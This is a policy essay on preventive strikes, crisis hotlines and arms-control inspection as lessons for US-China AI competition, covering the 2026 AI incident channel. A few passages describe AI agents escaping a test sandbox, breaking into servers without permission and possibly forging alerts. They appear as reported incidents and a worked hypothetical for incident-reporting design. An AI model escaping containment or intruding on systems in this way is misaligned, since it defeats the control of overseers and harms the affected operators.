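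After Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist from prison and put him to work on a secret weapons program. The program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and its budget rose from $400 million to $10 billion. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no covert weapons program until the attack triggered one. Reiter says Hussein had ordered a bomb in 1979, but the source is the memoir of an Iraqi scientist whom several others accuse of exaggerating.

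Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid argue that it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which was slower and harder. Braut-Hegghammer agrees on this point, but she finds that Iraq was still on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later, when the Gulf War stopped the program. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reported from declassified files that the State Department's intelligence branch had warned that the attack might have done more harm than good, and had predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

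In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar. The attack seems to have ended the program. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. President George W. Bush thought the Air Force could destroy it easily, but he refused. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons program, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium. A government looking at a rival's data center would have the same problem, because it could identify the building without knowing what it was for.

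Syria bulldozed the ruins and didn't retaliate. Israel probably helped by staying silent. It did not officially admit to the attack until 2018, so the Syrian government could act as if it had nothing to avenge. An attack on a data center would be hard to keep quiet if customers noticed within seconds that it had gone down.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief gives a rough rule that fits both cases. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it, as Syria apparently did. A state with more skill and investment may respond with a more determined effort, as Iraq did, and one that has mastered the whole process may speed up. The leading AI companies in the United States and China are at the advanced end of this range.

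### Sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had reached the controls of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until many broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

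Stuxnet is the best precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project, and its effect was modest. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced the destroyed ones fairly quickly. Iran had more enriched uranium at the end of 2010 than at the beginning. A 2015 agreement limited the program far more, until the United States withdrew in 2018.

Stuxnet spread to computers in other countries, which is how outsiders found it. American prosecutors later charged hackers working on behalf of the Iranian government with attacks on dozens of American companies, mostly banks, between 2011 and 2013. Many analysts saw those attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet. But neither side went to war over this, so the case also supports the view that cyber sabotage can stay well below the level of war.

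### The false alarm of 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear, chemical and biological programs. The United States invaded the following March. Investigators then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

The nuclear evidence against Iraq had consisted largely of a few suspicious purchases. The CIA believed that aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were for centrifuges, but experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were better suited to artillery rockets. Documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. International inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. Shortly before the invasion, they reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but the United States did not treat this as a reason to wait.

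Iraq's past made the mistake easier to make. Hussein had used chemical weapons, sought a bomb for years and obstructed inspectors. The extent of Iraq's secret nuclear work had also shocked analysts in 1991, and they were determined not to underestimate it again. That secrecy was partly a response to the Israeli raid of 1981, so an attack meant to remove a danger helped push Iraq to hide its program, which later made false reports more believable.

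Saddam Hussein added to the confusion about Iraq's weapons by letting Iran think he might still have banned ones. A government that boasts about its AI to impress investors or frighten a neighbor runs a similar risk, because it can't control who else believes the boast.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from bomb grade. UN inspectors had measured the stockpile, so the evidence for this warning sign was unusually strong. It was less clear whether Iran meant to build a bomb, and American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that it was not building one. Israel attacked on June 13, and the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites on June 22. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving notice, several at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed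 on June 24.

In an early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years. On February 28, 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, Israel and the United States began a new campaign against Iran over what Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) called its alleged nuclear program.

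The attacks badly damaged Iran's nuclear plants but left much of its uranium unaccounted for. Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had no information on the stockpile in June 2026, a year after the first attacks. The agency's director told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that he believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites. In August, experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that there could be enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

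Getting it out would probably take weeks or months of work with special machines and protective suits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*. That gives Iran's enemies some chance of noticing. But Iran's atomic chief said in late August that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until there was an approved procedure for wartime inspections, according to an Iranian state report, PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

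The attackers therefore gained time but knew less about Iran's stockpile. Before June 2025 they could read its size in an inspector's report, and a year later they had to guess. It is too early to tell whether the attacks have made Iran's leaders more determined to build a bomb. But the case supports Fuhrmann and Kreps on retaliation, since Israel and the United States twice attacked a country that could hit back with missiles.

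### Why nobody has struck a nuclear-armed great power

No state has made a large preventive strike on the weapons program of a great power that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969, when its troops were fighting Chinese troops on the border. That August it threatened to attack China's nuclear sites, though historians still disagree about whether the threat was serious. China had been testing bombs for five years but had few ways to deliver them. In response, Beijing agreed to talks, but that autumn it also sent leaders out of the capital and put its forces on alert, preparations that make a crisis more dangerous.

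Fear of nuclear retaliation can't be the only reason states held back from attacking. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in 1949 or China in 1964, before each had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Both were huge countries with hidden sites, and both could have hurt American allies with ordinary armies. A nuclear arsenal adds the threat of much worse retaliation to these obstacles.

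A nuclear arsenal doesn't prevent every attack, either. Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, although Israel had nuclear weapons. The missiles missed, and Israel did not fire back.

There are also few serious examples among great powers. Some influential Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviets considered striking China in 1969. If leaders had a one-in-three chance of ordering an attack in each case, both cases would still pass peacefully about 44 percent of the time. The arguments about retaliation are therefore a better reason to expect restraint than the fact that neither case led to an attack.

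### How well the comparison fits AI

Civilian status probably wouldn't protect a data center. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful research and it was under international inspection. Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian reactor that a West German company had begun building to produce electricity.

The successful strikes had simple targets, though, since Iraq and Syria each depended on one reactor that had taken years to build with foreign help. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that a strike could also frighten off suppliers, as when France refused to rebuild Osirak. AI companies use many sites and can keep copies of a model in several. A developer whose data center burned down would lose expensive chips and some months of work, but it would keep what it had learned. An American company could readily buy replacement chips from American designers. Export controls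 would make this harder for Chinese companies, so a strike on China's data centers might do more lasting damage than an equal one on America's.

Applied mechanically, the factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified suggest that the United States is more likely to attack China than the reverse. China has an authoritarian government, disagrees with the United States about a great deal, and fought it in Korea. Much of the writing on MAIM is instead about China sabotaging an American lead. But the statistical pattern comes only from targets without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about whether either country would actually attack.

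A rival's intentions are harder to judge when private companies develop its AI. Saddam Hussein controlled Iraq's nuclear program, so Israel had to judge one man's plans. An AI company has its own plans, which its government may not know in detail. It also serves customers around the world, and some of its data centers may be in other countries, so attacking them would draw those countries into the dispute.

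A delay may also matter more in AI. In 1964, setting China back four or five years did not seem enough to justify an attack, because China would eventually get the bomb anyway. If the leading AI companies are only months apart, a six-month delay could change who comes first. A government that expected the first country to gain a permanent advantage might take risks for that delay that Lyndon Johnson would not take for a much longer one. It would gain little, though, if its rival could rebuild in three months.

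The most important difference may be that AI has nothing like a nuclear test. Officials in 1964 disagreed about when China would test, but they all knew what a test was, and the approaching date forced them to decide what to do. Afterwards, radioactive debris showed what kind of bomb it was. Some officials still talked about attacking, but top leaders would no longer consider it unless China first committed a major act of aggression. With AI, there may be no day when a rival has undeniably succeeded and it is plainly too late to attack. Supporters of a strike could keep arguing that there was still time, citing test scores that their opponents interpreted differently.

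## Hotlines and notice of incidents

A government alarmed by something in a rival's AI program could ask the rival about it. The nuclear powers began building dedicated communication links for such questions after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev.

A good hotline lets a government correct a false alarm, explain an accident, or ask for time to find out what happened. Asking for time may be the most valuable use, since most false alarms look weaker after a second check.

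A hotline cannot make a hostile state's messages believable, because a government that had just launched a covert attack would also call it an accident. In terms of Schelling's rule, a message lowers *p*, the estimated chance that the rival is attacking, only if a peaceful government is more likely than a hostile one to send it.

### What Washington and Moscow built

The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on August 30, 1963. It used teletypes rather than telephones because officials feared that leaders would misread a tone of voice or a hurried translation. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour to check that the line worked.

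Over the next 25 years the two governments added agreements that said what they had to tell each other, and when.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the two sides | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hotline, 1963** | Nothing. Leaders use it when they want to. | It carries threats as easily as reassurance. |
| **Agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971** | Immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war, and of unidentified objects on missile warning systems | Each government decides for itself whether an incident qualifies. |
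| **Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972** | Warships keep clear of each other, signal what they are doing and don't simulate attacks. The two navies meet every year to review incidents. | It does little about submerged submarines. |
| **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987** | A permanently staffed office in each capital exchanges routine notices. | The offices don't negotiate in a crisis. |
| **Launch notifications, 1988** | At least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile test, with the planned date, launch area and impact area | It covers only the two countries' own missiles. |

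Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft toward it. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the planes but didn't know the pilots' orders, and a hotline is well suited to supplying that kind of information. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

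The hotline was less useful in the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973. Leonid Brezhnev used it on October 23 to complain to Richard Nixon that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But the most dangerous message of the crisis, a warning that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own, came a day later through the Soviet ambassador. American officials responded by raising the alert level of their forces around the world, and they expected Moscow to notice. Although they had a working hotline, both governments chose to communicate partly through troop movements, probably because each thought the other would take those more seriously than words.

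The Incidents at Sea agreement was less ambitious and arguably more successful. During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships had often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The agreement set rules for captains and gave the navies a private annual meeting where officers could complain about incidents without involving their foreign ministries. Those meetings continued even when relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and dangerous encounters became less common. But in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Better signaling couldn't have resolved the underlying dispute, which was about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

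The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers made notifications routine. Unlike leaders who use a hotline once every few years, an officer who receives thousands of ordinary messages that turn out to be accurate has some basis for judging an unusual one and knows that people at the other end are monitoring the line.

### An exercise and a rocket

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the steps leading to nuclear use. Soviet intelligence had followed this annual exercise before, but the 1983 version used some new procedures. East-West relations were very poor that autumn. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and the KGB had been collecting signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany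 and Poland on higher alert.

Historians dispute how close the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer came to causing a war. A 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Nate Jones, who has published many of the documents, also considers the danger real. Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders understood it was an exercise and never expected an attack. Any documents that would settle the question are mostly in Russian archives.

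On either account, advance notice could have provided only some of the reassurance needed. Soviet planners had long worried that NATO would use an exercise as cover for an attack, and announcing the exercise would not reassure someone who believed that. Nobody in Moscow used the hotline to ask about the exercise, and American officials didn't learn until months later how worried some Soviet officials had been. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany who knew about the Soviet alert, probably helped by advising against raising the American one in response.

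A simpler failure occurred on January 25, 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights and it resembled a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, but within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

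Norway had told Russia's foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Some accounts describe the episode as the closest Russia has come to launching its missiles by mistake, while skeptics suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it at a time when his war in Chechnya was going badly. Even on the skeptics' account, a correct notice did no good because it didn't reach the people watching the radar.

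A notice could have prevented the 1995 alarm if Russian officials had passed it on to the operators, who lacked one fact and would have had little reason to doubt it. The officials who were frightened in 1983, however many there were, doubted NATO's intentions, so another fact about the exercise would have done much less to reassure them.

### When Beijing doesn't answer

The United States and China agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defense ministries in 2008. They also set up regular talks on safety at sea in 1998, and in 2014 they agreed on rules for encounters between ships and to notify each other of major military activities. On paper, these arrangements resemble those between Washington and Moscow, but they have worked much less well in emergencies.

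On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. For roughly the first half-day, American officials could not get a senior Chinese official to take their calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defense ministry said the United States had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation.

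Analysts usually give several reasons for China's reluctance to use crisis hotlines. Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, so in the first hours of a crisis nobody who answers the phone could say anything useful. Beijing also withholds communication to show displeasure. It suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and agreed to resume them only late in 2023. Many Chinese officers also object to the purpose of the hotlines. They argue that if hotlines make American patrols near China's coast safer, the United States will run more patrols.

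These reasons suggest different remedies. Better equipment would solve none of the problems. Letting a duty officer send a standard reply, such as "we have received your message and are checking", would help when the officer lacks the authority to answer. It would do little about a deliberate refusal, which leaders have to settle with each other before a crisis.

China and the United States have sometimes managed to communicate about military risks. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack around the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that no attack was coming, and called again in January 2021 after rioters stormed the Capitol. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much the calls helped, but they addressed the kind of fear that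 could make a government strike first. The Chinese side took both calls, although conditions were calmer than in 2001. China also gave the United States some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, even though the two countries have no standing agreement on launch notices like the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1988.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

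The diplomacy of 2026 began in general terms when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xi Jinping had proposed the phrase, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn.

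The idea of an incident channel became public on September 20, a few days before that visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The negotiators made the proposal easier to agree on by leaving out chip export controls, China's main grievance. On September 24, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had just held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

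Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments then published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange will take place "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's text calls it AI throughout.

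Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the channel and the dialogue together as one of the eight outcomes. It also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI incident looked like an attack, that memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because soldiers would be among the first to react.

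Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. He noted that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a closer match because it also involved reporting one's own mistakes, but it specified what had to be reported.

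Bessent gave the fullest American description in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), drawing on the Treasury's text, reported that the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models.

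The phrase "its own models" leaves a large gap. Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models, so a criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital. Beijing might not know about the attack, and it could reasonably say that it isn't responsible for a model it no longer controls. The word "serious" is just as unclear. In June, according to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether one unauthorized login was serious enough for an alert.

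Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the gathering the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, and that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi describes no specific safety mechanism.

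A day later Bessent announced something more concrete, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported at the end of November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Human involvement could mean anything from studying an attack plan for an hour to pressing a button when a prompt appears. The word "major" may also exclude the small automated cyber operations that seem most likely to start a misunderstanding.

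| Undertaking | What has been agreed | What lacks detail in early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dialogue on AI** | Regular exchanges on risks and benefits, with one due in November | The agenda, the membership and any published result |
| **Incident channel** | To set one up | Which incidents count, who sends and receives alerts, how fast, and when it opens |
| **Humans in military decisions** | By Bessent's account, no major operation without a human | The meaning of "major" and "involved", and a Chinese text that confirms it |
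| **Military crisis communication** | To finish a memorandum soon | The memorandum |

The incident channel does not appear to be working yet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing it on November 12, and neither has since announced that it is open. They could have opened it quietly, but Shenzhen was an obvious occasion for both presidents to announce it. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

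The agreement could still be useful despite its slow start. Washington and Moscow took more than two months to open a teletype line after agreeing on every technical detail, and the AI channel still lacks its details. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported analysts' view that the September summit was useful mainly because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. A more serious worry is that the channel seems to sit with economic officials. Bessent runs the Treasury, and the first AI talks took place inside trade negotiations. Trade officials can stay in touch even when the militaries aren't talking, but a notice that reaches a commerce ministry at night may not reach the people defending the country's networks, which is roughly what went wrong with the Norwegian rocket.

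### One message, from the laboratory to Beijing

Suppose an American laboratory is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Its AI agents escape the test environment and break into the servers of a large Chinese cloud company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nobody in the US government ordered this or knows about it.

Engineers first have to notice the incident. The laboratory then has to confirm what happened and decide to tell the government. Officials have to agree on a message, and it has to reach a Chinese official who can act on it. The table gives invented but plausible times for these steps, in hours.

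| Step | Ordinary diplomacy | With an incident channel | With a channel and fast reporting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory notices a problem | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Laboratory confirms it and tells the government | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Government agrees on a message | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Message reaches the right Chinese official | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **90** | **83** | **52** |

The hotline alone saves only seven hours. Requiring laboratories to report a suspected escape within two hours and having officials draft the first notice in advance together save another 31 hours. Negotiators in Shenzhen or Miami can agree on the hotline, but the larger saving depends on what each government requires of its own companies.

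Even 52 hours may be too long. If the Chinese company discovers the intruders after 24 hours, Chinese officials will face an unexplained attack from American computers for more than a day. They would do better to ask Washington about it. Suppose they do so two hours after the discovery and include the addresses the attack is coming from, and Washington passes the question to the main laboratories. If one laboratory recognizes its own machines within another six hours, China will have an explanation by hour 32 instead of hour 52.

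Bessent's description covers alerts about a country's own models but doesn't mention questions to the other country. The 1971 agreement allowed both. China might hesitate to ask, because a question would reveal to a real attacker what China had detected. But it could ask about one address without disclosing the rest.

The first message should be short, and as much of it as possible should be something that the recipient can check.

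| What Washington tells Beijing | Can Beijing check it? |
| --- | --- |
| An American company has lost control of AI agents, and they are attacking servers in China. | Partly. It can find the attack. |
| The agents are using these addresses and these stolen passwords. | Yes, within minutes, in its own records |
| The company cut off the machines it knows about at 14:00. | Yes, if the traffic from them stops then |
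| The agents may have copied themselves elsewhere. | Not at first, but it knows to keep looking |
| The American government did not order this. | No |
| The next message will come at 18:00. | Yes, by waiting |

Washington would care most about the part of its message denying intent, but a denial alone is very weak evidence. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 50 percent chance that the attack is deliberate. They think an innocent government would call it an accident 95 percent of the time and a guilty one would do so 80 percent of the time. The denial should then only lower their estimate to 46 percent.

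The addresses and passwords are much better evidence, because they let China end the attack. Suppose an innocent government would be able and willing to hand them over 60 percent of the time, and a saboteur only 6 percent of the time, because doing so would end its own operation. Receiving them should lower China's estimate of the probability of sabotage to about 9 percent. If China expects them and doesn't get them, its estimate should rise to about 70 percent. An American official who holds them back to protect a company's secrets could therefore make an accident look like a deliberate attack.

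A clever saboteur might reveal one operation to hide another. If Chinese officials think that a guilty government would do this 20 percent of the time, the same details lower their estimate only to 25 percent. But if Washington had already reported several small incidents, and Chinese engineers had found each report accurate, officials in Beijing would have some basis for trusting the next one. This is a reason to set the threshold for "serious" fairly low, although doing so would mean more paperwork and more embarrassment for the companies.

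The recipient also has to know the message is real. An AI that can break into a cloud company might forge an alert or block one, so the channel shouldn't run through ordinary office networks, and operators should test it constantly, as they did with the 1963 hotline.

If the laboratory were Chinese, the hardest step would probably be getting permission to notify Washington. The company would report to a regulator and the regulator to the leadership, and perhaps nobody in between would dare to tell the Americans that a Chinese AI was attacking their hospitals. A rule letting an officer send a first notice without asking would matter even more in Beijing than in Washington. Xi would have to approve it in advance, giving a fairly junior official the right to admit a Chinese failure to the Americans.

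Either government would also reveal information by sending the alert. An American alert might calm Chinese officials who feared an attack, but it would give those who feared falling behind a new reason to worry.

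## Inspection and monitoring

When a government explains an accident over a hotline, the other side has to take much of the explanation on trust. In arms control, verification means checking, by inspection or monitoring, that a state is doing what it says. During the Cold War, verification calmed some fears that promises could not, although it sometimes made the weaker side more nervous.

### Counting missiles from space

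In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. By late September they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, based on new satellite photographs and reports from a spy in Moscow. The true number was probably even lower, and the United States was well ahead.

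The same evidence showed how few targets an American surprise attack would have to hit. That September, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined such an attack. In October a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was ahead, which ended years of Soviet bluffing. Many historians count this among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. A state may relax in the same way if it learns that its AI program is safely ahead, but its rival would then know that others can see its weakness.

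Satellites later made it possible to limit missiles by agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares the failed 1964 talks on freezing missile forces with the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced an agreement in 1972, and attributes the difference to better satellites. By 1972 each side could use its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, to count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. Both sides promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

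The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because satellites could see them. Both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. An AI agreement that limited only chips would similarly encourage developers to put more effort into better algorithms.

### Inspectors on the ground

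The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many were on trucks, which could move at night and evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study American stealth technology and factories.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled for limited inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspectors watched the gates of one missile factory in each country around the clock. One permitted Soviet missile looked much like a banned one, so American inspectors used a sensor that could tell them apart without revealing the permitted missile's design. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and American intelligence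 later concluded that Russia had developed a banned missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that American and Soviet planes photograph each other's territory, and Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, allowed unarmed flights at short notice over North America, Europe and Russia. The host country's officials flew along, the cameras had an agreed resolution, and any member could obtain the pictures. The pictures helped small countries without satellites more than they helped the United States. Russia restricted some flights, the United States withdrew in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

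The IAEA has the broadest experience inspecting civilian technology that could be used in a weapons program. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material present, and use seals, cameras and chemical samples to detect tampering. Before 1991 they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a large secret program, some of it at the same complex as the declared material. Governments responded by giving the agency wider access in countries that agreed to it.

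In 1992, the IAEA's chemical analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. This was a technical success, but it led to a crisis in which the Pentagon planned an attack on the country's main nuclear site. A 1994 agreement ended the crisis, and inspectors then monitored a freeze on plutonium production for eight years. Accurate monitoring reassures a government only when its rival is behaving well, and a report of bad behavior may start the argument for a strike.

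### What has lapsed

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Six months later, Kommersant's *How America's "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two countries were not negotiating.

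| Arrangement | What it let states check | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **SALT I, 1972** | Missile launchers, by satellite | Replaced by later treaties |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Destruction of missiles, and what left two factories | Ended in 2019 |
| **Open Skies, 1992** | Military sites, from the air | Continues without the United States and Russia |
| **New START, 2010** | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Expired, with no replacement |
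| **IAEA inspections** | Civilian nuclear material | Continue in most countries, but not at Iran's bombed sites |

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen on November 19 to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The United States and Russia still monitor each other by satellite, but neither has inspectors at the other's missile bases. China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces, though it admits inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has procedures for protecting trade secrets.

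### Why inspection can make a state less safe

States could avoid enormous costs by agreeing to arm less, and inspectors with enough access could usually catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are nevertheless rare because of a "transparency–security trade-off". The inspected state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that the other side would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race.

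A hypothetical example shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 30 by secretly breaking an agreement and lose 20 if it were caught. It would have no incentive to cheat once the chance of getting caught exceeded 60 percent. The other state values the agreement at 50. Using only its own satellites, it would detect 20 percent of violations and learn enough to make a surprise attack worth 30. Inspections would detect more, but each additional ten percentage points would also give its military planners information that raises the value of an attack by 4. At 70 percent, an attack would be worth as much as the agreement. The detection rate must therefore be between 60 and 70 percent to deter cheating without making an attack worth more than the agreement.

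The gain from cheating might rise to 80 if a government expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance. Inspections would then have to catch more than 80 percent of violations, but a detection rate above 70 percent makes an attack tempting, so no level of inspection works. Negotiators could still rescue the agreement by designing inspections that reveal less information useful to an attacker. If each ten-point increase in the detection rate raised the value of an attack by only 2, an attack would be worth 46 even with perfect detection, still less than the agreement. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory limited what inspectors learned in this way.

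Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of failure. The agency that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also protected him, so inspectors who questioned its staff or searched his palaces could learn how to overthrow him. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to remove him. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. Many accounts say he also wanted Iran to believe he still had them, but Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, find no good evidence for that.

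Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how badly prepared it was.

Inspecting an AI data center would involve a difficult trade-off between transparency and security. Satellites already reveal where most large data centers are, so admitting inspectors would not give away the location. But an inspector could steal the model, or learn which power equipment is hardest to replace or how to get into the network. The inspector's monitoring device might also give attackers a way into the network.

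| What inspectors need to establish | What they could also learn | A way to reveal less |
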